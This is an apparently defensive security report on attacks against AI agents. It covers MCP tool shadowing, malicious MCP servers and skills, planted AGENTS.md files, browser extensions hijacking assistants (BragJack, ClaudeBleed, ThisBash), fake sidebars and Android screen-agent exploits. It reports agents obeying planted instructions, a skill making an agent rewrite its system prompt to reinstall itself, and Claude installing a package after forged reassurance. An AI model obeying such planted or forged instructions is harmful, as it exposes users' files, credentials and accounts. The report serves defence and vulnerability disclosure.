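MCP had no authorisation framework when it launched in November 2024. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the later changes. In March 2025 the protocol adopted a framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without its password by giving the program a token, a credential that grants limited access. The June 2025 revision required each token request to name the service the token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another service. In November 2025 the protocol began recommending a new way for host programs to identify themselves to login services.

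For the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires a host program to check which login service issued a response, when the response names one, before exchanging the response for a token. The host program must keep its credentials for each login service separate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, these changes make it less likely that one organisation's systems will mistakenly accept a credential from another.

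These rules should make it much harder for the currency server to obtain the employee's mail token and log in to the mailbox. But the server doesn't need the token for shadowing, because the host program itself sends the altered message to the genuine mail connector, using the token that the mail provider issued for that purpose. The request passes authentication because it did come from the employee's agent.

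In shadowing, the confused deputy is the model, and the attacker doesn't have to get past a login. MCP's security guidance uses the term for a different problem, in which attackers get through a login without the user's consent by using a proxy server, which passes requests on to another company's service (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

### Is there a boundary inside the context window?

MCP's rule that servers should not see into one another limits what each server can read, but not how its text can influence the model's use of another server's tools. For example, a currency server can follow this rule while its tool description changes what the agent does with the user's email.

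The specification makes the host program responsible for controlling interactions between servers and enforcing security boundaries. The June 2025 revision contains the same principle (Model Context Protocol, 2025). However, the specification does not define a boundary between servers within the context window or require the host program to build one. The July 2026 revision made large changes to connections, caching and authorisation, but none of its listed changes separates one server's text from another's once both are in the context.

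A draft proposal for the Model Context Protocol would add annotations about trust and sensitivity. A host program could use these annotations to decide where data may go, but it would have to enforce those decisions itself and would need a reliable source for the annotations.

Host programs can build stronger boundaries without waiting for the protocol to change, as IsolateGPT does by giving each app its own model and context. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested a set of defences that includes enforced limits on transfers between MCP servers, signed tool calls, labels that record where data came from, and an isolated place to run code. Across 847 scenarios, the defences reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. Because this result covers the whole set, it does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping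 the servers apart.

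## How do hostile packages and planted files get into an agent's setup?

A local MCP server is an ordinary program and, unless something confines it, has the employee's access to files and the network. It can therefore do harm without going through the model, and keeping servers' text apart in the context window does not prevent this. A skill's scripts have the same access once the agent runs them. A hostile currency server could copy the whole receipts folder before the agent converts any amounts, even if its tool description is accurate.

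The attacker's main problem is then getting someone to install the program or getting a file into a folder where the agent looks for instructions.

### Malware that starts with the server

In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro described two fake MCP servers on GitHub. They posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges and offered to check a trader's volume and reward points. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the malware started before the agent made its first tool call, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). One part of the malware stole data, and another replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own.

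The user made the decisive choice by downloading the server and adding it to the agent's configuration, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. The coding agents had no flaw, and the attackers did not try to mislead the model.

Users who made that decision probably relied on GitHub's signs of popularity, which the attackers had faked. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts, and a bot wrote nearly all the updates that made the projects seem active.

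The attackers' addresses received about $49,900, starting in February. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were, and the sum covers all payments to those addresses. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports 36 live repositories in the operation, so the two servers may account for only part of the money.

Other hostile packages do the job they advertise. In 2025 a developer published an MCP server that impersonated Postmark, a service for sending email. The package, mentioned earlier, was harmless for fifteen versions before an update made it secretly copy each outgoing message to the developer. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* explains that the assistants using the package had no way to detect the extra recipient. Unlike in shadowing, the mail server itself was hostile, so separating it from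 other servers would not have protected the messages. Woollacott's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that Koi Security, which analysed the package, put installations at 1,500 a week, though one company can install the same package many times.

Checking the publisher's name would have exposed the Postmark impersonation, but it does not help when attackers take over a genuine package. According to *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), attackers did this in September 2026 to two packages of MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. One was a plugin for OpenClaw. The altered packages installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

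Malware can also reach an agent through packages unrelated to MCP. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes how packages from a fake start-up programme stole data and redirected AI agents' requests to services the attackers controlled.

### Skills that changed after they became popular

A skill's instructions can lead the agent to install malware using the user's access rights, so the skill itself doesn't need to contain a malicious script.

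Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs one campaign from the summer of 2026. On 2 July an attacker set up a look-alike of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, and people were installing them. They were still identical to the originals and harmless. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions. The same day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.

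A reviewer who approved the skills on 5 July would have been right about their contents that day. Treating that approval as covering later versions under the same name would have been a mistake. The attacker also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful instruction was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

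By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of people, because Vercel doesn't track unique users and the total adds up counters for skills that refer to one another. Some installs also date from when the skills were still harmless. The number of victims is unknown. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, though copies may survive elsewhere.

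The same attacker twice published related malware on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Defenders spotted one package in under two hours and the other within an hour, although both recorded downloads until 26 July. The skills kept trending for three weeks. PyPI has had years to build a community of people and companies who scan it, which probably explains part of the difference. The content also matters, because the PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing code itself, while the skills contained only ordinary-looking instructions that led to it.

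Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the dangerous ones got Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run files from an attacker's server. One skill had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. Zenity announced these findings together with a free service that runs a skill in a sandbox, with fake credentials as bait, and records what the agent does. The service can reveal behaviour that reading the skill's text would miss, but it would still have passed the Paperclip copies on 5 July.

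### Planted instruction and settings files

An attacker may not need the user to install anything. Coding agents look for an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the folder where they start, and treat it as guidance from whoever runs the project. That is reasonable if only the project's developers can write to the folder, but not in a Downloads folder, where browsers save files from anywhere.

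In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported finding a planted instruction file on a customer's machine. VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a long document that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file presented installing a malicious package as routine preparation for the user's task. Forever's monitoring blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

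Forever then tested similar files on two products. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. The tests show that the attack works reliably enough to matter, but they are weaker evidence about which product is safer in general, because one company ran them with files it wrote itself.

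Forever also showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. The firm could not determine how the file in the customer's case arrived, as David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, but its executive summary implies that a website planted it by describing the two together. The customer's case is evidence that somebody is trying planted files on real machines, whereas the web route is only a demonstration.

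About half of Forever's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder, and they had started more than 1,300 sessions there with Claude Code alone. David advises never starting an agent there or in any other folder the user does not control.

Coding agents often follow instruction files even when the files conflict with the existing code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) tested this without an attacker. Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file. Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result, which it is trained to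 rank lower.

If Wu is right, a stranger's text carries more authority with the model in a planted file than on a web page. Text from a web page would reach the model as a tool result, which the model would have some reason to distrust. Wu found that one sentence in the user's own instruction file, giving priority to the existing code, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence fixes the problem of outdated conventions, but it would not obviously help against a planted instruction to install something, since such an instruction doesn't have to contradict any code.

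Planted files also persist across sessions. *Bad Memory* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a University of Washington study that compared attacks from outside sources with instructions already planted in an agent's memory and instruction files. It reports that the planted instructions succeeded far more often. The most capable models often refused to follow them but left them in place, so the agent would read them again in the next session. A refusal that looks like a success in a test may therefore only postpone the attack, especially if the user later switches to a weaker model.

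Changes to an agent's own configuration persist in the same way. One skill that Zenity found instructed the agent to alter its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives in every session, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it.

Google Cloud reports that malware scanners that match known signatures often miss malicious settings and instruction files, because the files are correctly written and do what such files normally do. Google uses a language model to assess what the files would cause a program to do.

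### How common are hostile skills and servers?

Several security companies have counted malicious skills and reached very different results. Bitdefender, whose count Unit 42 cites, and Koi, in *ClawHavoc* (2026), both examined ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, soon after it opened. The antivirus company ESET examined a much larger collection, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

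| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | About 17% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (about 8%) |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled while its percentage fell, because ClawHub grew even faster, so the falling percentages do not show that the problem is shrinking. ESET also classed around 25,000 skills as suspicious, so its figure depends heavily on how it separated malicious skills from suspicious ones. None of these percentages measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on what people search for and which skills the registry lists first.

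Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to a single operation. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers, and these appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. The operation recorded more than 14 million downloads, but that figure includes thousands of repositories unrelated to agents.

The security company OX Security surveyed where MCP servers run and who controls their addresses, but did not count malicious servers. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by OX's research lead, covers 15,465 servers from five registries, which came down to 5,095 distinct hostnames. Of these hostnames, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, which may matter for a company's data rules but is not a sign of hostility. About 0.45% sent traffic through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that these servers run on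 personal computers.

Expired addresses are more worrying because an attacker could exploit them without users making a new mistake. OX found that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, though only six were on domains that anyone could register, for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server.

Coding agents also sometimes install MCP servers themselves, choosing names they learned in training, so the user may not have chosen the server. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that some of these servers are abandoned packages with serious flaws that nobody will fix.

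### What vetting can catch

OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of the 11 MCP registries it tested accepted a malicious server without the kind of review app stores do before listing software. Only GitHub's registry blocked it. Straiker, another security company, found that real attackers had listed a malicious copy of a server for Oura Ring health data in legitimate registries and backed it with a network of fake GitHub accounts.

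After the reports of February 2026, ClawHub added two scanners and began blocking downloads of skills they flagged. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. That is far fewer than the 824 that Koi found, but the two searches used different methods, so the difference does not measure how well the scanners work.

A code review can't show which code a remote server runs to answer the agent's requests. As OX points out, the server's operator can publish harmless source code and run something different. If the company's mail connector runs on the provider's computers, the company is trusting the provider, whatever the public code looks like.

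Docker's *Securing the Docker MCP Catalog* describes a stricter process for a curated list. Docker ties each local server to an exact version of its source code. When the developer proposes an update, Claude Code and Codex review the changes and label the risks, and a person makes the final decision. This addresses the weakness behind the Postmark and Paperclip cases, in which a harmful update escaped suspicion because the earlier history was harmless. However, the reviewing agents become a new target, since they read code that an attacker may have written. Docker acknowledges this and treats agents that work on untrusted code as untrusted.

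### Signing and pinning

A digital signature on a package can show who released it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher is honest. The Paperclip impostor could sign files as the look-alike organisation, and a signature check would correctly confirm that they came from there. The attacker published one of the impostor's PyPI packages through an authenticated release process linked to a public repository, but the source code in that repository was a decoy and did not match the package. Users who trusted the link would have inspected the wrong code.

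Version pinning means configuring the host program to run one exact release of a server, so that a later, hostile release does not replace it. (The pinning discussed earlier applies to tool descriptions.) Pinning a harmless version would have protected Postmark users. But a server usually depends on dozens of other packages, and pinning the server does not necessarily pin those packages.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that the network-security company Corelight pinned a server in its own lab to a single release, yet in five weeks an administrator's workstation loaded 15 different combinations of the packages that the server depends on. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The developers had supplied a list of exact dependency versions, but the program that launched the server ignored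 it and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

Those changes were not attacks, but an attacker who took over any one of the packages, even for an hour, could have run code on that workstation. MCP servers there made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, but ordinary users would follow these installation instructions.

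Corelight tested full freezing by installing five servers once from complete lists of exact versions, switching off update checks and launching the installed copies directly. The installed packages did not change over two weeks and 457 launches.

Freezing package versions also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody has to watch for vulnerabilities and update the frozen copy. An administrator might do this nightly, but an employee with a currency tool probably never will. Bishop Fox, a security firm, recommends that organisations do this centrally by keeping an internal registry, treating community packages as untrusted, and reviewing each one again before changing its pinned version.

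Freezing also covers only the files already on the disk. The fake cryptocurrency servers downloaded their malware after they started, and the altered Paperclip skills led the agent to download theirs. A frozen copy of either would have passed every check for changes, but the attacker could still have changed what was downloaded.

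## What can a browser extension do to an agent?

The note-taking extension in the expense example can alter the pages the agent reads, even though it has no part in the claim. If the agent is an assistant built into the browser, the extension may also be able to give it instructions.

### How a browser assistant gets its orders

According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), many browser assistants have two parts, which Forever Security calls the "body" and the "brain". The body is a privileged browser component that, depending on the product, can see the screen, open files, use the camera or click on things. The brain is a model on the vendor's servers that decides what the body should do. The body accepts commands from a single trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome or perplexity.ai in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

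If the expense agent worked this way, the employee would type the request into a panel showing the vendor's page. The page would send the request to the model, the model would return an order to open the expense site, and the page would pass that order to the body. The page is therefore part of the host program. It is also part of the trusted computing base for almost any claim about the agent's actions, because the body may not be able to tell the model's orders from orders that someone else put into the page.

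A web page is an awkward place for such an important component, because many extensions exist to change web pages. Unit 42 explains that browsers give web pages fewer privileges than extensions. An extension may modify a page, but the browser should stop it from controlling another extension or the browser itself. A browser assistant weakens this protection by letting a page control part of the browser, so an extension that changes the page could gain that control too.

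Extensions could interfere with AI chat pages even before those pages could take actions. In 2025 the browser security company LayerX showed that extensions without special permissions could reach users' prompts in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. The main danger then was that an extension would secretly copy private data. When an assistant can act, an extension with the same access can also make it send emails, share files and submit forms.

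### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection works only if the model mistakes content for an instruction. In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated such attacks against Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to carry out an attack.

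An extension that controls the trusted page doesn't need the model to make this mistake, because it can send the model a request in the user's name through the user's normal channel. It may also be able to send the body an order in the vendor's name, without involving the model. Forever Security uses the term "prompt forcing" for attacks in which the attacker controls the agent's input channel. In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) also distinguishes this kind of attack from prompt injection, because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions.

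Defences against prompt injection may therefore miss it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, describes two safeguards that operate outside the model's judgement. Detectors scan tool results, such as the text of a web page or an email, for hidden instructions. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user originally asked for, and blocks the action if they don't match.

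In Anthropic's tests, prompt injections that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. The rate for Claude Fable 5 with both safeguards was 0.3%. These figures are weak evidence about hostile extensions, because Anthropic's post covers only instructions hidden in web content. A forged request does not arrive in a tool result, so the detectors would probably not examine it. The classifier would compare Claude's actions with the forged request and might well find that they match.

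The model can still refuse a forged request that would be harmful no matter who sent it, or question one that seems odd. But users often have good reasons to forward an email or share a file, and an attacker who can read the model's replies can also answer its objections.

### BragJack: one method, five products

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which one extension took over the assistants in five products. The extension needed permission to change web pages and the browser's network traffic, both common permissions that ad blockers use. The results differed because the assistants have different powers.

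| Product | What the extension reached | Official record and fix | Reported bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots and browser profile, but not control of an agent | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile and browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, fixed on 2 July 2026 | $5,000 |
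| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | $600 |

The two findings with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, are the best supported. Google reproduced the Chrome flaw before fixing it, according to Unit 42, and Microsoft released a fix for Edge. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that the vendors took the reports seriously, but the bounty figures also come from Forever Security. The Hacker News reports no sign that anyone has used these methods in a real attack.

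BragJack grew out of the Gemini panel flaw that Unit 42 reported. Google learned of the flaw in October 2025, and Weizman described it publicly in March 2026. Extensions could already change the Gemini page in an ordinary tab, which was expected and gave them no special powers. Chrome gave the same page special powers when it loaded in the Gemini panel, but failed to stop extensions from changing it there. An extension could therefore use those powers once the user opened the panel.

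The flaw was in how Chrome protected the panel, so exploiting it did not require the model to misread anything. The official description, as summarised by the security training organisation SANS, attributes the flaw to "insufficient policy enforcement" in the component Chrome uses to embed a web page.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the Chrome flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw's official score is 4.2. An extension that controls an agent can still do harm. For example, it might file a false expense claim through an employee's own login, if the agent had access to the expense site, whereas an extension that could only turn on the camera would be of little use for this.

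According to Forever Security, Comet was the worst case because Perplexity had designed the whole browser around its agent and given the agent broad powers. An extension that took control of the agent could read any file on the computer. Vendors can therefore limit the damage by giving the agent fewer powers, even if they cannot fully secure the page that controls it.

### The disputed patches to Claude in Chrome

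Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that accepts some messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In April 2026, LayerX found that it trusted any script running on that site without checking who had put it there, a flaw LayerX named ClaudeBleed. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that LayerX used the flaw to share files from Google Drive, send email as the user and copy private source code from GitHub. LayerX's test extension declared no special permissions, but it had to run a script on claude.ai.

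LayerX reports that Claude consistently blocked attempts to share an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers then changed what the page displayed so that a sensitive action looked routine, and Claude carried it out. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, told CyberScoop that this manipulation of the agent's surroundings was the most sophisticated part of the attack, and that it made the agent's actions look legitimate "from the inside". Neither the request nor the page was what it appeared to be, so environmental integrity had failed in two places.

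LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and would remove the affected code in a coming release. The 6 May release kept that code but added approval prompts for sensitive actions. LayerX found that the prompts gave no protection when Claude was in its "Act without asking" mode, and that an extension could start a session resembling this mode even if the user had chosen to approve each action. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

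Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from writing their own prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks. Later in May, Manifold found that another extension could still start these tasks, because Claude in Chrome treated a click made by a script as a click by the user. Three of the tasks involve reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) calls the fixed list "a real improvement", since an attacker can no longer submit arbitrary prompts. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the patch did not restrict who could start the tasks.

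The severity of this flaw depends on the user's settings. In the default mode at the time, the user had to click an approval box before Claude could read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the forged task ran without the user's approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, as expected when the fault is in the extension.

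Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports within a day and closed both. It said the forged click was part of the ClaudeBleed problem, which remained open "pending a complete fix". The other report described a way for Claude's side panel to start without asking for approval. Anthropic classed it as informative because only Claude in Chrome could start the panel this way, and only for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended. The Hacker News agrees that an attacker had no direct way to exploit this weakness, but warns that a future flaw could create one.

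Anthropic marked its internal report on the forged click as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News found both weaknesses still present in the version released on 7 July, so Manifold was right that the code had not changed. Outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

Anthropic took Claude in Chrome out of beta in August. Claude now approves actions itself if it classifies them as safe, unless the user turns this feature off. In July, the approval box was the main obstacle to a forged task. If the forged-click flaw remained, a classifier that checks actions against the apparent request would be a weaker obstacle, because that request would be the attacker's. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the flaw.

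### ThisBash: from a web page to the desktop

In the cases so far, the extension and the assistant were in the same browser. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes an attack, published on 4 November 2026, that starts in the browser and ends with commands running on the computer itself.

The attack relies on Dispatch, a feature that lets a person send Claude a task from a phone to carry out on their desktop computer. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude can use the computer's local files, connectors, plug-ins and apps. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. An extension that controlled the website could therefore send instructions to Claude Desktop as if they came from the user.

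In the test, a script on the website sent four messages asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but installed it after a follow-up message, written as if by the user, reassured it. The package opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to show that it could run code. With the same access, a real attacker might have stolen files or installed lasting malware.

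Claude asked for approval before acting, but the approval buttons appeared on the web page that the script controlled, so the script could click them. Claude in Chrome's May patch was stronger in this respect because it put the prompt in a side panel that other extensions could not directly operate. LayerX recommends tying each approval to one specific action and letting it be used only once. That would prevent the reuse of an old approval, but it would not help when the attacker can approve a new request. The extension should not have been able to operate an approval prompt shown by the desktop app itself.

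The hostile extension can be on a different computer from the one that runs the commands. Weizman describes an employee who signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop. An extension on the employee's home computer could then send commands to the laptop, even if the company had vetted every extension on the laptop. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) points out that the researchers did not demonstrate this case. Their test used one computer. They say they have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at their customers' workplaces.

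The attack also requires the user to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop and to have turned Dispatch on. The computer must be awake with the desktop app open. The researchers report no real attacks.

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. According to the researchers, Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming to do so by the end of the month. Dispatch was still available after October. On 6 November, The Hacker News found no mention of a retirement on Dispatch's help page. According to the page, Dispatch was closed to new users, but existing users on some plans could keep using it "for now".

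Retiring Dispatch would not necessarily solve the wider problem. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session is not enough evidence that the user has authorised a command on a computer. He claims that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, permit the same attack, but his article includes no test of either. The risk in Cowork may depend largely on where the session runs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says people can start sessions from claude.ai, and the Dispatch help page distinguishes cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers, from tasks that run on the desktop. An extension that took over a cloud session might reach the user's connected accounts without being able to run commands on the laptop.

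### A fake assistant that deceives the person

An extension can also imitate the real assistant without tampering with it. In October 2025, the browser security company SquareX showed how an extension could add a copy of an AI sidebar to any page the user visits. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* reports that SquareX demonstrated this against Comet and ChatGPT Atlas and argued that Edge, Brave and Firefox were susceptible too. The extension needed permission to access websites and store data, as many popular extensions do.

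The fake sidebar gets its answers from a real language model, so it behaves normally most of the time. The extension alters the answer only when the user asks about certain subjects. A user asking about cryptocurrency services might get a link to a fraudulent site, and one asking how to install a program might get commands that give the attacker access to the computer.

With a fake sidebar, the victim is the user, who carries out the harmful action. OpenAI designed the agent in Atlas so that it could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. These limits do little against a fake sidebar, because the user can do all three. Training the real model better does not help either, because the user's question never reaches it.

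The attack needs more cooperation from the victim than BragJack does, because the user must ask a suitable question and then follow the advice. But it needs no flaw in the assistant, since an extension with permission to change pages can draw a convincing imitation of its panel as easily as any other content. Unit 42 found that before Google fixed the Chrome flaw, an extension could show fraudulent content inside the real Gemini panel, which would have been even more convincing.

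### "The user has to install the extension first"

All of these demonstrations need a malicious extension in the victim's browser, except a version of the fake sidebar that a website builds into its own pages. Unit 42 acknowledges that extension attacks often attract little interest because of this requirement. A vendor can reasonably reply that such an extension is already dangerous and that no assistant can make it safe. Weizman agrees that a malicious extension can read sensitive pages and act through the user's logged-in accounts without an AI agent's help.

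The reply is less convincing as a claim that the attack is unlikely. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes more than 19 Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls, injected malicious code and stole saved login details. In TechStrong TV's *How AI Broke 20 Years of Browser Security Progress*, LayerX's chief executive says that 99% of users have at least one extension and 75% have some with high or critical permissions. LayerX sells protection against extensions, and its figures may reflect the companies it works with. They suggest that powerful extensions are normal but don't show that hostile ones are.

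An extension may also have been harmless when the user installed it. Unit 42 has seen attackers hijack or buy legitimate extensions and then send malicious updates to people who already had them. The note-taking extension could become malicious this way without the employee making any new decision, much as the Postmark server and the Paperclip skills did.

How much the attacker gains depends on what the extension could already do. If the extension can change every website, it can read the employee's webmail directly, so taking over Claude to read the same mail adds little. If it can run scripts only on claude.ai, the same takeover gives it access to mail it could not otherwise reach. The reply, like the "already compromised" objection, fails where the takeover adds powers the extension never had, such as running commands on the computer.

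Vendors have not always relied on this reply. Google and Microsoft fixed their flaws, and Anthropic accepted the Dispatch report as valid. Chrome's rules for extensions exist to contain code the user chose to install, so an assistant that lets such code escape those rules weakens a protection the browser already offered.

Malwarebytes advises users to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they don't fully trust and limit the assistant's access to sensitive accounts. Removing extensions helps against all the extension attacks described here, but not if a trusted one becomes malicious after the review. Limiting the assistant's access to accounts would reduce the damage in that case, although it would not stop a fake sidebar. For the expense claim, the employee could give the assistant access to the expense site and the receipt but not to the rest of the mailbox.

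## What can other apps and local processes do to an agent?

Some agents work through the screen. The host program takes a screenshot, the model decides where to tap or what to type, and the host program sends that input to the device as if a person had made it. This lets an agent use apps that offer it no tools. It also relies on the screenshot being accurate and the screen staying the same until the input arrives, and another app can break either assumption.

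This matters most on phones, which keep apps apart. An Android app can't ordinarily read another app's private files or press its buttons. An agent that works through the screen can read what other apps display and press their buttons, because the user has allowed it to. A hostile app can therefore mislead the agent into doing things in other apps that the hostile app couldn't do itself.

### What a screenshot leaves out

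*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Android agents against 11 kinds of attack. In most of the attacks, the attacker was a harmless-looking app that the user had installed and might have allowed to draw over other apps, as floating chat windows do. With seven of the nine agents, a transparent window over a button caught the agent's tap in all ten trials. The screenshot showed the button but could not show the invisible window that would receive the tap.

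An attacker can also mislead these agents without installing anything. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can only post content inside ordinary apps, such as product descriptions, which makes the attacker a text supplier in the terms used earlier. Misleading text written by people misled the seven agents 28.8% of the time on average.

That figure probably understates what a persistent attacker could do. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused attack texts from *Hijacking JARVIS* against an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10.6% succeeded. When a program rewrote each text over as many as 15 attempts, using the agent's reactions as feedback, the success rate rose to 81.8%.

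*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) presents seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool. The attacker is again an app on the phone with no special control over the system. Each attack exploits something the agent assumes without checking.

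| What the agent takes for granted | Permission the hostile app needs | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| A person could see any text in the screenshot | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| The display shows every pixel in the screenshot, including the corners | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| A login screen belongs to the app it appears to belong to | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 |
| A saved screenshot stays the same until the agent collects it | Shared storage | 4 of 5 |
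| Only the keyboard app receives what the agent types | None | 3 of 5 |
| No other app can watch text arrive in a form | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 |
| Text from the screen is safe to use in a command on the computer | Depends on how the text reaches the screen | 4 of 5 |

Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and where an attack applied, it succeeded in nearly every trial. For faint text, hidden corners and altered screenshot files, however, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model read the planted content, whether or not the agent then obeyed it. The fake login screen is stronger evidence, because every agent tried to enter the user's credentials there in all 20 trials. The attack on typed text depends little on the agent, because an accessibility service, which exists for tools such as screen readers, can also record what a person types.

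In one demonstration, planted text did lead to a harmful kind of action. A user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message, and a hostile app got the agent to run a command, itself harmless, on the computer connected to the phone. The app had permission to draw over other apps and write to the phone's shared storage, but it could reach the computer only through the agent.

Zhang and colleagues trace the attacks to three causes. The agents treat the screen as a reliable record of the device's state. Android does not fully separate apps, which can draw over one another and may share storage. The agents also use debugging tools for everyday operation, which weakens protections that ordinary users would otherwise have.

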